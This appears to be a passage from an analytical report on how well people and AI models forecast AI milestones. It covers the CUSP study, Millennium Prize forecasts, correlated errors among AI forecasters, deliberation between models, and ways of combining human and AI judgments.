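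In this test, the model was familiar and the benchmark was new, whereas someone forecasting a milestone on FrontierMath knows the benchmark but must guess how future models will perform. They also know the current score, which helps a lot. The median forecasts in AI Digest's 2025 survey missed by about 10 points on average across the four benchmarks scored in percentages, even though they were made a year ahead.

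### Forecasting dated advances

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* is the study closest to real milestone questions. It introduced a test called CUSP, with questions based on 4,760 scientific results published between January 2024 and March 2026, including 1,141 in AI. Six models were asked to predict whether an advance would happen by a given date, which of four approaches would achieve it, and in which month it would appear. They also had to propose a method of their own.

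To limit leakage, the researchers dated each result by its earliest public appearance and removed newly coined names from the questions. They also reported scores separately for results that appeared after each model's training data ended.

The earlier comparison between people and GPT-4o on 100 AI-related events comes from this study. A predicted date scores e^(−0.1*d), where *d* is the error in months, so an exact date scores 1 and a date six months off scores 0.55. The table adds results for GPT-4o and newer models on all the AI questions, but without the evidence packets that both the people and GPT-4o had in the comparison.

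| Forecaster | Will it happen? | Which approach? | Date score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 100 events with evidence | 73.0% | 67.0% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, same events and evidence | 52.5% | 40.0% | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o, all AI events | 54.3% | 45.6% | 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, all AI events | 60.2% | 76.5% | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4, all AI events | 46.4% | 81.7% | 0.47 |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | – |

People beat GPT-4o on all three tasks. Their date score is equivalent to missing every date by about four months, and GPT-4o's to missing every date by about six. But people had more recent information. The researchers recruited them after many of the events had happened and told them to skip any they recognised. Someone who doesn't recognise a paper from 2025 still knows roughly what AI could do that year, while GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023.

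The study did not repeat the comparison with a newer model. GPT-5.4 chose the right approach more often than the people did, though on a different set of questions. It had seen many of the results in training, but this probably explains little of its success, because across all fields it was only about four points less accurate on newer results. GPT-4o's low score on that task is therefore a poor guide to how current models perform. The newer models were much less impressive at predicting whether an advance would happen.

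That task has its own problem, however, because a result marked "no" may still have been achieved. The "yes" questions describe a published result, and the "no" questions describe a version that the researchers altered. For example, one paper reported a material that blocks about 70 decibels of electromagnetic interference, and the altered question asked about 75. The correct answer is "no" because the paper did not report 75, although another laboratory might have achieved it. Even with unrestricted web search, GPT-5.4 answered only 55% of the questions about newer results correctly, so many of its errors must come from how it read the questions or from the answer key, rather than from an inability to predict the results.

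The six models did better on the questions closest to milestones, averaging 64% on 59 questions about AI benchmarks, compared with 50% on AI questions as a whole. This is weak evidence because the researchers highlighted the highest-scoring topics out of many, and some models' training data included the outcomes.

### Do the models expect advances too late?

All six models predicted later dates than the true ones, which the researchers call a systematic tendency to expect advances too late. GPT-5.4's median error was 6.5 months for results after its training data ended, and GPT-4o's was 26 months.

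At least part of this lateness comes from how the researchers chose the questions. CUSP's date questions cover only advances that had happened by March 2026. Suppose a forecaster correctly thinks that each of many advances is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 24 months, and predicts month 12 for all of them. If the researchers stop collecting after seven months, the advances in their sample will have arrived after 3.5 months on average. The forecasts will then look 8.5 months too late on average, even though the forecaster made no mistake.

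CUSP tests timing only on advances that had already happened. This could account for much of GPT-5.4's error, because its training data ended in August 2025, about seven months before the last result in CUSP. It is less likely to account for all of GPT-4o's error, because CUSP covers more than two years of results after that model's training data ended. A fair test of timing would also include advances that had not yet happened.

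CUSP has a small set of questions of this kind, with outcomes that nobody knew at the time. One, from April 2026, asked when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, would rise from 79.6% to 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May. All six models had predicted a later date, but even a forecast of June would have been too late.

Another question concerned Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,500 difficult academic questions. In April 2026 the best score was 56.8% for models without tools such as web search, and 64.7% for models with them. The table gives forecasts of the best score from three of the six models, first without tools and then with them.

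| Model | October 2026 | April 2027 | October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63% / 74% | 72% / 78% | 74% / 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% / 71% | 64% / 72% | 68% / 73% |
| GPT-OSS | 68% / 75% | 70% / 73% | 70% / 78% |

The forecasts for October 2026 can now be scored, but only against results from the same kind of test. In April, tools added 7.9 points to scores, more than the 6.2-point gain GPT-5.4 predicted for models without tools. Comparing its 63% forecast with the score of a model that used tools could make an accurate forecast look far too low.

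GPT-OSS, a small open model from OpenAI, predicted that the best score with tools would be 75% in October 2026 and 73% six months later. These forecasts can't both be right, because a record score can't fall. The model seems to have answered each question separately. Anyone who uses a language model for milestone forecasts should check for contradictions like this, which can be found before the outcomes are known.

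### The Millennium Prize question

Forecasters have also tried to predict when AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. People have solved only one of them. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

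Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve such a problem until about 2054. For LEAP (2025), the organisers asked 277 experts for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the problems. Murphy and colleagues report a median of 60% by 2040. This question was broader than the survey's because it also covered a proof by mathematicians who had a lot of help from AI.

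Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) has much stricter criteria. The AI must work independently, and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal must publish the proof. In June 2026, the 17 forecasters' median prediction was December 2035.

Alexander reports that in summer 2026, "top human and AI superforecasters" gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. He doesn't name the forecasters or say which survey or system produced the figure, so it can't be attributed to LEAP's superforecasters or to any particular AI forecaster.

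These forecasts look very different, but they can be put on a common scale. If the chance of a solution is the same every year, a probability *p* over *t* years implies a yearly chance of

$$h = 1-(1-p)^{1/t}$$

| Forecaster | Forecast | Implied chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Median of about 2054 | 2% |
| Todd | 7% by December 2027 | 3% |
| LEAP experts, late summer 2025 | 60% by 2040 | 6% |
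| Metaculus users, June 2026 | Median of December 2035 | 7% |
| Unnamed superforecasters, summer 2026 | 5% by the end of 2026 | 10% |

The calculation assumes that Todd made his forecast in late summer 2025 and that the superforecasters had half a year left. The figures are only rough, because the true chance has probably risen over time. Still, the 5% that Alexander gives as an example of failure implies the fastest progress of the five. By the same calculation, the researchers' median of 2054 leaves about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026, even though that median sounds absurd after OpenAI's announcement.

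Two other Metaculus questions concern AI and the Millennium Prize Problems. clearthis and Caracoa, in *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, asked about a solution before July 2025. In November 2024 the 73 forecasters gave it a 1% chance, and it did not happen. isinlor (2020), in *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI*, asked whether AI or people would solve the next one. In November 2025 the 230 forecasters gave AI a 38% chance. That forecast doesn't directly show how soon they expect AI to solve a problem, because the next solution could be 50 years away.

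Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted such a solution. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies' claims, called it "pure fantasy".

### Can anyone score these forecasts yet?

OpenAI's result had not been formally validated when Todd wrote on 24 October 2026, and he thinks validation could take several years. If mathematicians find a serious gap in the proof, forecasts that seem far too low will turn out to have been reasonable.

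Even if the proof holds, the two questions could resolve differently. LEAP's question would resolve in AI's favour even if mathematicians did much of the work. Metaculus's question would depend on how independently the AI worked, and it could not resolve in AI's favour until a journal published the proof, so any resolution date might be years after the AI finished.

The score of the 5% forecast depends most on the question's resolution rules. If the question counts the date when the AI produced a correct proof, later validation could make the answer yes. If mathematicians must accept the proof by the end of 2026, the answer is probably no. The forecast's Brier score would be about 0.90 for a yes and 0.0025 for a no, so whether it failed can't be judged without knowing which rule applies.

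If the answer is yes, LEAP's 60% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.16, better than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The score would be the same whether the solution came in 2026 or 2039, so it would be weak evidence of whether the experts expected progress at the right speed. Testing that would require their forecasts for earlier dates.

### Two explanations for the low forecasts

One of two explanations Alexander describes for why forecasters have underestimated AI is bad luck. Even a well-calibrated forecaster will see some unlikely events happen, and because AI's abilities improve together, the surprises come in clusters. Dozens of apparent mistakes may therefore be a single mistake about how fast AI would improve between 2022 and 2026.

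The other explanation is that the usual forecasting method doesn't suit AI. Good forecasters normally start from a base rate and adjust it a little for the case at hand. One Millennium Prize Problem has been solved in about 26 years, which gives a base rate of roughly 4% a year, or about 2% for the second half of 2026. If the unnamed superforecasters started from this base rate, their 5% forecast was more than double it, but still low. Alexander suggests that reasoning from a big idea, which usually works less well, may work better for AI. His example is scaling laws, the regular improvement of AI models as developers use more computing power and data.

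Bad luck can easily explain many misses in one year if the benchmarks share an underlying trend. Suppose each forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low. The outcomes on ten benchmarks would all exceed their forecasts about once in 1,000 years if the benchmarks were independent, but in about half of all years if they depended entirely on one trend.

It doesn't explain misses over several years as easily. Forecasters know last year's results when they make this year's forecasts, so a good forecaster's mistakes in one year shouldn't predict the direction of the next year's. Four years of underestimates in a row would then have a one in 16 chance. This is unlikely but not impossible, and AI Digest's survey for 2025 shows a more mixed record than Alexander's "every year" suggests.

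Evidence that the method is at fault is also mixed. Todd followed AI trends closely and still put the chance of a Millennium Prize solution at only 7%. He had not expected FrontierMath scores to approach 100% so soon, and he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. So following trends isn't enough if the forecaster doubts that they apply to the question.

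In CUSP, models dated AI advances more accurately than advances in other sciences, with an average date score of 0.46 in AI and between 0.19 and 0.29 in the other named fields. One might expect the opposite if the usual method suited AI especially badly. But the scores measure only the size of the errors, not whether the forecasts were too late, and AI papers may be easier to date. In the 2022 tournament, experts' greater optimism about technology made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. This fits the idea that AI is unusual, though it could equally be luck.

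### Asking a model to expect fast progress

AI forecasters may be too cautious about AI. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that prompting a model to pretend it agrees with people who expect very rapid progress, such as the AI Futures Project, doesn't fix this. They said the model raises its estimates on all AI-related questions instead of adjusting each one according to what that view implies.

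The difference matters because faster progress does not make every AI-related event more likely. It might raise the chance that a model reaches 90% on a benchmark this year but lower the chance that the benchmark is still in use in three years. A forecasting model that really reasoned from the fast-progress view would raise some estimates and lower others.

Raising every estimate could still improve accuracy for a while, much as recalibration does, if the models' forecasts of benchmark scores are all too low by a similar amount. But it would make the forecasts worse as soon as progress slowed. Alexander reports no accuracy scores from such an experiment, so it is unclear whether the prompt left accuracy unchanged or reduced it.

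He also considers asking for conditional forecasts, such as whether a policy would do good if AI far beyond human ability arrives by 2030. That avoids asking the model to adopt a view, but AI systems have been weak at conditional questions. Whatever made them wrong about the speed of AI progress might also distort their answers about its consequences.

Models also sometimes overestimate the pace of progress. One CUSP question was whether a system would score 90% on Aider Polyglot, a programming benchmark, by June 2025. GPT-5.4 found scores of about 85% and wrongly answered yes, on the grounds that progress was rapid. Telling it to expect faster progress would have made this mistake more likely.

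### Outcomes that could separate the explanations

The two explanations imply different results for new forecasts. If the misses were bad luck, outcomes should now fall above and below the median forecasts about equally often, with no extra overestimates to balance the earlier misses. If the method is at fault and forecasters keep using it, most outcomes should continue to exceed the forecasts. Under the bad-luck explanation, the chance of five more years of underestimates in a row is only 3%.

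LEAP's forecasts from spring 2026 offer an early test, because the panelists already knew about many of the previous misses. They predicted when AI would complete, with 80% success, tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The best result was 1.5 hours at the time of the survey and 3 hours 6 minutes in May. Getting from the May result to eight hours takes about 1.4 doublings, so even the superforecasters' date implies that each doubling takes more than a year.

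If AI reaches eight hours by early 2027, all three groups will again have greatly underestimated the pace of progress, and the bad-luck explanation will look weaker. If it takes until 2028 or later, the superforecasters' caution will look justified. One trend can't settle the matter, so a stronger test would add questions that depend less on general ability, such as how many people use AI at work or how much companies spend on it.

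Forecasters may also change their methods, which would make the result harder to interpret. Todd says that he corrected his two main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved. If others do the same, the underestimates will stop even if the old method was at fault. Survey organisers could address this by using the written reasons to separate forecasts based mainly on past frequencies from those based on a trend or a theory of AI progress. If the second group is more accurate only while progress is fast, its advantage was probably luck. If it is also more accurate when progress slows, because forecasters who watch the causes of progress see the slowdown coming, then the usual method suits AI badly.

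## What happens when many forecasters consult the same AI

If AI forecasters are too cautious about AI, people who rely on them may all become too cautious. Averaging their forecasts can't cancel a mistake they all took from the same tool. An AI tool can therefore make each person more accurate while the group's average barely improves or gets worse.

No study seems to have measured how consulting the same AI affects people's forecasts of AI milestones. Tests on other questions suggest that AI models often make similar forecasts, though one striking measure of how much their errors overlap is misleading.

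### Why individual gains can vanish in the average

Suppose each of *n* forecasters makes errors that average zero and have variance *s*², and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of *r*. The error of their average forecast then has variance

$$s^2\left[r+\frac{1-r}{n}\right]$$

Each person's error has a part that everyone shares, with variance *rs*², and a part of their own, with variance (1 − *r*)*s*². Averaging divides the variance of the second part by *n* but doesn't change the shared part. For three forecasters, the variance of the average error is 0.47*s*² if the correlation *r* is 0.2 and 0.85*s*² if it is 0.77. Adding more forecasters cannot bring the second figure below 0.77*s*².

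Consulting the same AI can make each forecaster more accurate but their average less accurate. In a hypothetical example, 100 people each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, so their average has a variance of about 0.21. If an AI tool cuts each person's variance to 0.7 but raises the correlation to 0.6, the variance of the average doubles to about 0.42.

An AI tool affects the accuracy of a large group's combined forecast mainly by changing the errors that members share. If it mainly stops people from making wild guesses, the combined forecast improves little, because those errors were already cancelling out. If it corrects an outdated benchmark score that everyone was using, the combined forecast improves as much as the individual ones do. If the tool supplies an outdated score, it gives everyone the same new error.

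AI help can reduce shared errors. In a cancer-diagnosis experiment described in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people who had AI help during the task scored about 26 on a measure of shared errors, compared with 47 for people without it. They were also more accurate individually and gained more from pooling their diagnoses. The superforecasting assistant in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment did not make the crowd less accurate either.

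Shared errors can greatly reduce the benefit of averaging forecasts. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examines forecasts of COVID-19 cases from many statistical and epidemiological models. If the models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated, averaging them would have improved accuracy by 97%. The actual improvement was 34%. Some of the shortfall probably came from bias in individual models, but many models also belonged to families whose errors had correlations above 0.95.

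### Evidence that an average leaves out

Averaging can also waste information when nobody has made a mistake. This is easiest to see in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because independent pieces of evidence add on that scale.

Suppose five people forecast whether an AI will reach a certain benchmark score by December. They start from even odds, a log-odds of 0. A published trend they all know adds 1.0. Each person also has a separate piece of evidence worth 0.4, such as their own tests of a new model or something they learned inside a company. Each person's total is 1.4, so all five forecast 80%, and the average is also 80%. But all the evidence combined adds up to 1.0 + 5 × 0.4 = 3.0, or 95%.

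Now suppose all five copy an AI that knows only the published trend. They all forecast 73%, and their forecasts leave out their own evidence. As the table shows, whether this is an improvement depends on what they would have done otherwise.

| What each person uses | Each person's forecast | Forecast from all the evidence the five used |
|---|---|---|
| Own evidence only | 60% | 88% |
| The AI's forecast only | 73% | 73% |
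| Both | 80% | 95% |

People who didn't know about the trend do better copying the AI than relying on their own evidence. Their average also improves, from 60% to 73%. But once they copy the AI, nobody can combine their separate evidence to reach 88%. People who add their own evidence to the AI's do best on both measures.

The example assumes that the pieces of evidence all point the same way and are independent once the outcome is fixed, and that everyone judges their strength correctly. It also assumes that whoever combines the forecasts knows which evidence the five people share. Simply adding their log-odds would count the trend five times and give 99.9%.

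Forecasters often approximate the right combination by pushing the average away from 50%. In this example, they would have to multiply its log-odds by 2.14. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking the right adjustment to how much forecasters' information differs. If everyone starts copying the AI, the right multiplier falls to 1, and using 2.14 would turn 73% into an overconfident 90%. An organiser who tuned this adjustment before people had AI tools should check it again.

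### How similar are the models' errors?

Consulting several AI models might preserve some variety, but only if the models differ. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared probabilities from three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on 568 Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The correlation between two models' errors, defined as the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), averaged 0.77.

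To check for leakage, Spiro removed 154 questions on which all three models had been extremely confident and right. The correlation was then 0.78. At 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. (The paper gives 1.3, but that is the limit for an unlimited number of models.)

Spiro concludes that the three models work like "a single oracle with noise". But much of the correlation could come from the way the study measures errors. When an event happens, every forecast below 100% is too low, so all the errors are negative. When it doesn't happen, they are all positive. The errors are therefore correlated even if the forecasters know completely different things.

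Suppose half of all events happen, and two forecasters have independent clues that are each right 70% of the time. Each forecaster says 70% when the clue points to yes and 30% when it points to no, so both are perfectly calibrated. Their errors have a correlation of 0.84, which is higher than the figure for the three models. For clues that are right with probability *a*, the correlation is

$$r = 4a(1-a)$$

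In this simple case, the correlation between forecasters with completely separate evidence is exactly four times their Brier score. The three models had an average Brier score of 0.175, so forecasters of the same accuracy would show a correlation of 0.70. This benchmark is rough, because the models were not well calibrated and the real questions may not have been evenly split, but it is close to 0.77.

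The same problem affects the comparison with people. Spiro says that human forecasters' errors are typically correlated at 0.1 to 0.3, but takes that range from earlier research rather than calculating it on the same questions. In the simple case above, a correlation of 0.2 would require clues that are right about 95% of the time. The human range may therefore come from a different kind of task or measure, so we can't conclude from it that AI models are three to five times as alike as people.

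A high correlation on this measure shows that a simple average gains little. Averaging three of the 70% forecasters improves their Brier score only from 0.21 to 0.19. But a high correlation doesn't show that the forecasters know the same things, because combining their three clues properly would improve the score to 0.16. A fairer test would measure the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't. In the example, the correlation would be zero in both groups.

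*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids part of this problem by using multiple-choice questions. It measures how often two models pick the same answer when both are wrong. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. The second result may partly reflect the questions, because accurate models tend to fail only where a wrong answer is especially plausible. This method can't work on yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer.

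### Newer models in a pool

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem with outcomes by comparing forecasts directly, using newer models and 113 Metaculus questions from 2025. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and a model the researchers had trained for forecasting differed more.

An identity shows why such differences matter. For any set of forecasts with average *p̄* and outcome *o*,

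$$(\bar p-o)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

The first term on the right is the average squared error of the forecasts, and the second is how much they differ from one another. A new model can help by being accurate, by producing forecasts that differ from the others, or both.

Aitchison and colleagues tried all 101 permitted ways of building a team of five forecasts from the five models. The best team took two forecasts from their own model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but the best team without it scored 1.7 points lower on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, since each could largely replace the other.

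The researchers chose the best team using the same questions they scored it on, and they give no confidence intervals. They also work at Mantic, which sells forecasts, and their own trained model received the most weight. The finding that similar models can replace each other is more reliable than the exact gains.

A larger analysis also suggests that weaker models can be useful. Peng and colleagues compared 70 AI forecasters on ForecastBench in 16 groups, some of them overlapping, each with more than 1,000 shared questions. In 11 groups, the weighted forecast of at least one pair of weaker forecasters matched or beat the strongest forecaster, and in all 16 some pair came within 5% of the strongest forecaster's Brier score. The researchers learned each pair's weights from separate data. But each group had about 70 pairs on average, so the best pair's score may include some luck if nobody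 could have identified that pair in advance. Combining more than two models didn't consistently help.

Someone forecasting AI milestones may therefore learn little from consulting a second, similar model. But neither study reports results for AI questions, and models from different companies could still be wrong in the same way about how fast AI will improve.

### Have people's forecasts moved towards the models'?

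Shared AI mistakes affect human forecasts only if people adopt them. To look for this, Spiro compared Metaculus's pooled forecasts before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The comparison covered 179 questions that were open throughout that period. For each, it used the last forecast before November and the first after 1 February 2023:

$$p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}=\beta_0+\beta_1(o-p_{\text{before}})+\beta_2(p_{\text{AI}}-p_{\text{before}})+\text{chance}$$

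The coefficient *β*₁ captures movement towards the eventual outcome, which new information would cause even without AI. *β*₂ captures any extra movement towards the AI's forecast. The estimate of *β*₂ was 0.023, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.027 to 0.073. At that estimate, a Metaculus forecast ten points below the AI's would rise by an extra 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

This is weak evidence that people were not copying AI. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, people gave a model's forecast a weight of 14%. If half of Metaculus's forecasters had given ChatGPT's forecasts the same weight, *β*₂ would have been about 0.07, which is inside the interval. Metaculus also combines forecasts by taking their median, which might hardly change if only a minority copied AI.

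A bigger problem is that Spiro took the AI forecasts from much later models than people could consult in early February 2023. The first version of ChatGPT was available then, but GPT-4 didn't come out until March. The later models' forecasts may have been quite different from ChatGPT's, so the study can't show how much people rely on current assistants.

Spiro also compared the models' average errors on five broad topics with people's. The correlation between them was 0.87 before ChatGPT and −0.28 afterwards. The paper suggests that the models had learned human biases from their training data. But if unusually few events in a topic happened, people and models would both look too optimistic about it, even if neither had learned from the other. With only five topics, the later drop could also be due to chance.

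On technology questions, the models' forecasts were 25 points too high on average, though this figure comes from only 24 questions. The forecasts of AI benchmark scores in earlier sections were too low, so a correction that suits technology questions in general could make AI milestone forecasts worse.

### Letting models deliberate

Models that discuss a question might use evidence that is lost when their forecasts are simply averaged. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested this on 202 resolved Metaculus questions, using models whose training data ended before the questions appeared. In groups of three, the models forecast separately, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and then forecast again. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others used three copies of one model. The models in a group received either the same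 background information or different parts of it.

The table gives each group's log loss, where lower is better. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the group's median forecast assigned to the actual outcome.

| Group | Before discussion | After discussion | *p*-value of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
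| Copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Discussion slightly improved forecasts in groups of different models, lowering log loss by 0.020, but did not help groups of copies of one model. A reduction of 0.020 means giving the actual outcome about 2% more probability, for example 61.2% instead of 60%. The improvement is uncertain because Schneider and Schramm ran four tests without correcting for multiple testing, and a standard correction would require a *p*-value below 0.0125. Using different models may have mattered as much as the discussion, since those groups had lower log loss before the discussion began.

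The experiment couldn't show whether the models had pooled their information, because that information, which came from summaries of Metaculus comments, did not make their first forecasts significantly more accurate. Xu and colleagues cite another study in which giving each AI agent different evidence kept the agents from simply following one another and led to more substantial revisions. A better test on AI milestones would first establish that the evidence improves forecasts, then divide it among the models.

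*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) tested deliberation on events that had not yet happened. Three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) forecast the winners of the 12 groups and 32 knockout matches at the 2026 football World Cup. They exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds to try to agree on a team and a probability. On 31 of the 44 events, the average of the forecasts agreed by four groups of models was more accurate than the average of the 12 original forecasts.

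The agreed forecasts were also statistically indistinguishable from Polymarket's prices, although the models knew only the names of the teams and could not search for news. But 44 events are too few to establish equal accuracy, and the favourites won 35 of them. Gemini alone was more accurate than the deliberating crowd, but it had been the least accurate of the three models on other tasks, so nobody could have known beforehand to rely on it.

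This study tested copies of one model on estimating the number of disks in a jar and judging whether a conference had accepted a paper, but not on forecasts. Discussion among the copies didn't significantly improve on their average in either task.

Both studies compared discussion with a plain average or median, which can be too cautious when people or models hold separate evidence, as the log-odds example shows. Discussion might therefore help only because it makes forecasts bolder, which a simple recalibration could do with less effort. Comparing the forecasts made after discussion with a recalibrated average would test this.

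### Judging separately, then combining

People can also preserve their own evidence by making a forecast before they see the AI's, and having someone else combine the two. Byun and Wilder (2026) worked out when this is guaranteed to help a person who doesn't know how accurate the AI is, in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*. The AI's forecasts must have a minimum relationship with the truth, and its errors must not be positively correlated with the person's. If the errors are positively correlated, a guaranteed gain requires a better AI or a less accurate person. Someone who knows both the AI's accuracy and how its errors relate to their own can gain from any new information it provides. A record of the AI's past milestone forecasts would therefore be useful even if it showed only moderate accuracy.

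Byun and Wilder also compared people's predictions of results from 43 social-science survey experiments with predictions from GPT-5 models. Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.22. Telling the model to reason as a contrarian changed the correlation to −0.34 and made the model less accurate. Yet combining its predictions with people's reduced the squared error by 6%, compared with 3% under the ordinary prompt.

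The reported correlation on ForecastBench was 0.96, but this figure is hard to trust because people's mean squared error was 0.514, about twice the 0.25 they would have gotten by answering 50% to every question. There may be a mistake in the data or in how the researchers coded the outcomes. Errors measured against yes-or-no outcomes also have the built-in correlation described above.

Combining separate judgments doesn't always make forecasts more accurate. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), people and language models predicted how a set of business ventures would do before anyone knew the results. No combination of a person and a model beat the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and combining strong forecasters with weaker ones generally made the predictions worse. The same could also be true for AI milestones if one forecaster is much better than the others and people can identify it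 in advance.

### Asking a second person to break ties

The hybrid confirmation tree, the method that Berger and colleagues proposed, is a simple way to combine yes-or-no judgments. A person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. If people are right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *m*, and all their errors are independent, the tree is right with probability

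$$hm+h^2(1-m)+hm(1-h)$$

If people are right 70% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, the tree is right 82.6% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a majority vote of three people. The tree needs an average of 1.38 people per question, compared with 2.42 for a vote that stops once two people agree.

Real errors are not independent, which reduces the benefit. Berger and colleagues applied the tree to six existing sets of judgments. Two were sets of forecasts, on 52 questions from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition and 422 from ForecastBench. The others covered skin cancer, deepfake videos and whether criminal defendants would be rearrested. In all six, the tree was more accurate than a three-person majority vote and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments, but it was less accurate than the AI alone. The tree also reduces each forecast to yes or no, so a 51% forecast counts the same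 as a 99% forecast.

For forecasters with an AI assistant, the more relevant comparison is between the tree and ordinary AI advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on ten sets of judgments, mostly about medical images, online reviews and misinformation. None involved forecasts of world events, though one covered rearrest. Overall, the tree was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received AI advice. Part of this gain may come from the fact that the tree used a second person's judgment in 22% to 49% of cases. A fairer comparison would also give the people who received advice a second person's judgment.

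The tree's advantage came mainly from cases where the AI was right. People who first disagreed with correct advice adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas the second person in the tree independently supported the AI 71% of the time. The tree did worse when the AI was wrong. People who received wrong advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time.

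Showing people answers from several AIs may not solve this. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made judgments about income, dating and whether offenders would commit further crimes. Advice from three AIs usually made them more accurate. Advice from five brought no significant gain in accuracy when the AIs were almost evenly split, which is when people most need help.

How well the tree would work for AI milestones depends largely on how often the AI is right. In the ten comparisons, the tree beat advice by 10.4 points when the AI was right and trailed it by 11.9 points when the AI was wrong. If those averages carried over, the tree would be better whenever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. The models tested on CUSP exceeded that rate on questions about AI benchmarks but not on AI questions overall, so the tree might help with benchmark questions and slightly hurt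 across AI questions as a whole. Recording people's milestone forecasts before and after they see AI advice would test this. It would also preserve any evidence in their initial forecasts that would be lost if they switched to copying the AI.

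## Who knows more, and whether AI tools spread it

An AI tool can spread only knowledge that it has or can find. One forecaster may beat another by hearing of a new benchmark score sooner, understanding its implications better, knowing unpublished results, or having a stronger AI model or paid data. A widely available assistant should help forecasters most with catching up on news and least with unpublished results. No study seems to have measured either effect on forecasts of AI milestones, so most of the evidence is indirect.

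### Finding public facts sooner

Public facts about AI can go out of date within weeks. OpenAI announced o3 during AI Digest's survey, and according to Epoch AI, some respondents still seem to have based their forecasts on the old SWE-bench Verified record of 55%, set by Amazon's Q Developer Agent, instead of o3's 71.7%.

An AI model whose training data ended just before the announcement would make the same mistake. If the prompt included today's date, the model might add that its figure could be old, but it still wouldn't have the new one.

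A web search can correct the error if it returns a page written after the change and the model relies on that page over its training. But old pages stay online, and a search may return one of those instead. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the length of task that each model can complete. The update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists a correction on 3 March 2026 to a mistake that had affected its measurements, and new results on 10 April, 15 April and 8 May. An assistant that finds an article from February could therefore miss three new models and repeat figures that METR has since corrected.

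Models get worse at forecasting as their knowledge ages. Besides the drop on true-or-false questions that Metaculus cites, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 11.3% over four years in tests with Daily Oracle, a benchmark of questions about the news. Giving the models relevant articles reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. AI records change faster than most subjects in the news, so outdated knowledge may hurt forecasts of them more.

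Correcting an outdated figure doesn't always improve the forecast. It probably helped on FrontierMath, but on SWE-bench Verified the median forecast was already too high. If everyone had known about the 71.7% figure, the median would probably have been even higher, and so less accurate.

A better starting figure might have made forecasts on the revenue question more accurate. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's outdated starting figure, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Applying the same growth to Epoch AI's better estimate of $6.4 billion gives about $21.8 billion, which closes 40% of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. However, Epoch AI made that estimate with hindsight, so an assistant might not have found it at the time.

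### Understanding the same facts better

People who know the same facts can still make very different forecasts. LEAP's spring 2026 question about METR's 80% time horizon is an example. This horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that an AI will succeed 80% of the time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours by the end of the year, slightly more than experts or the public.

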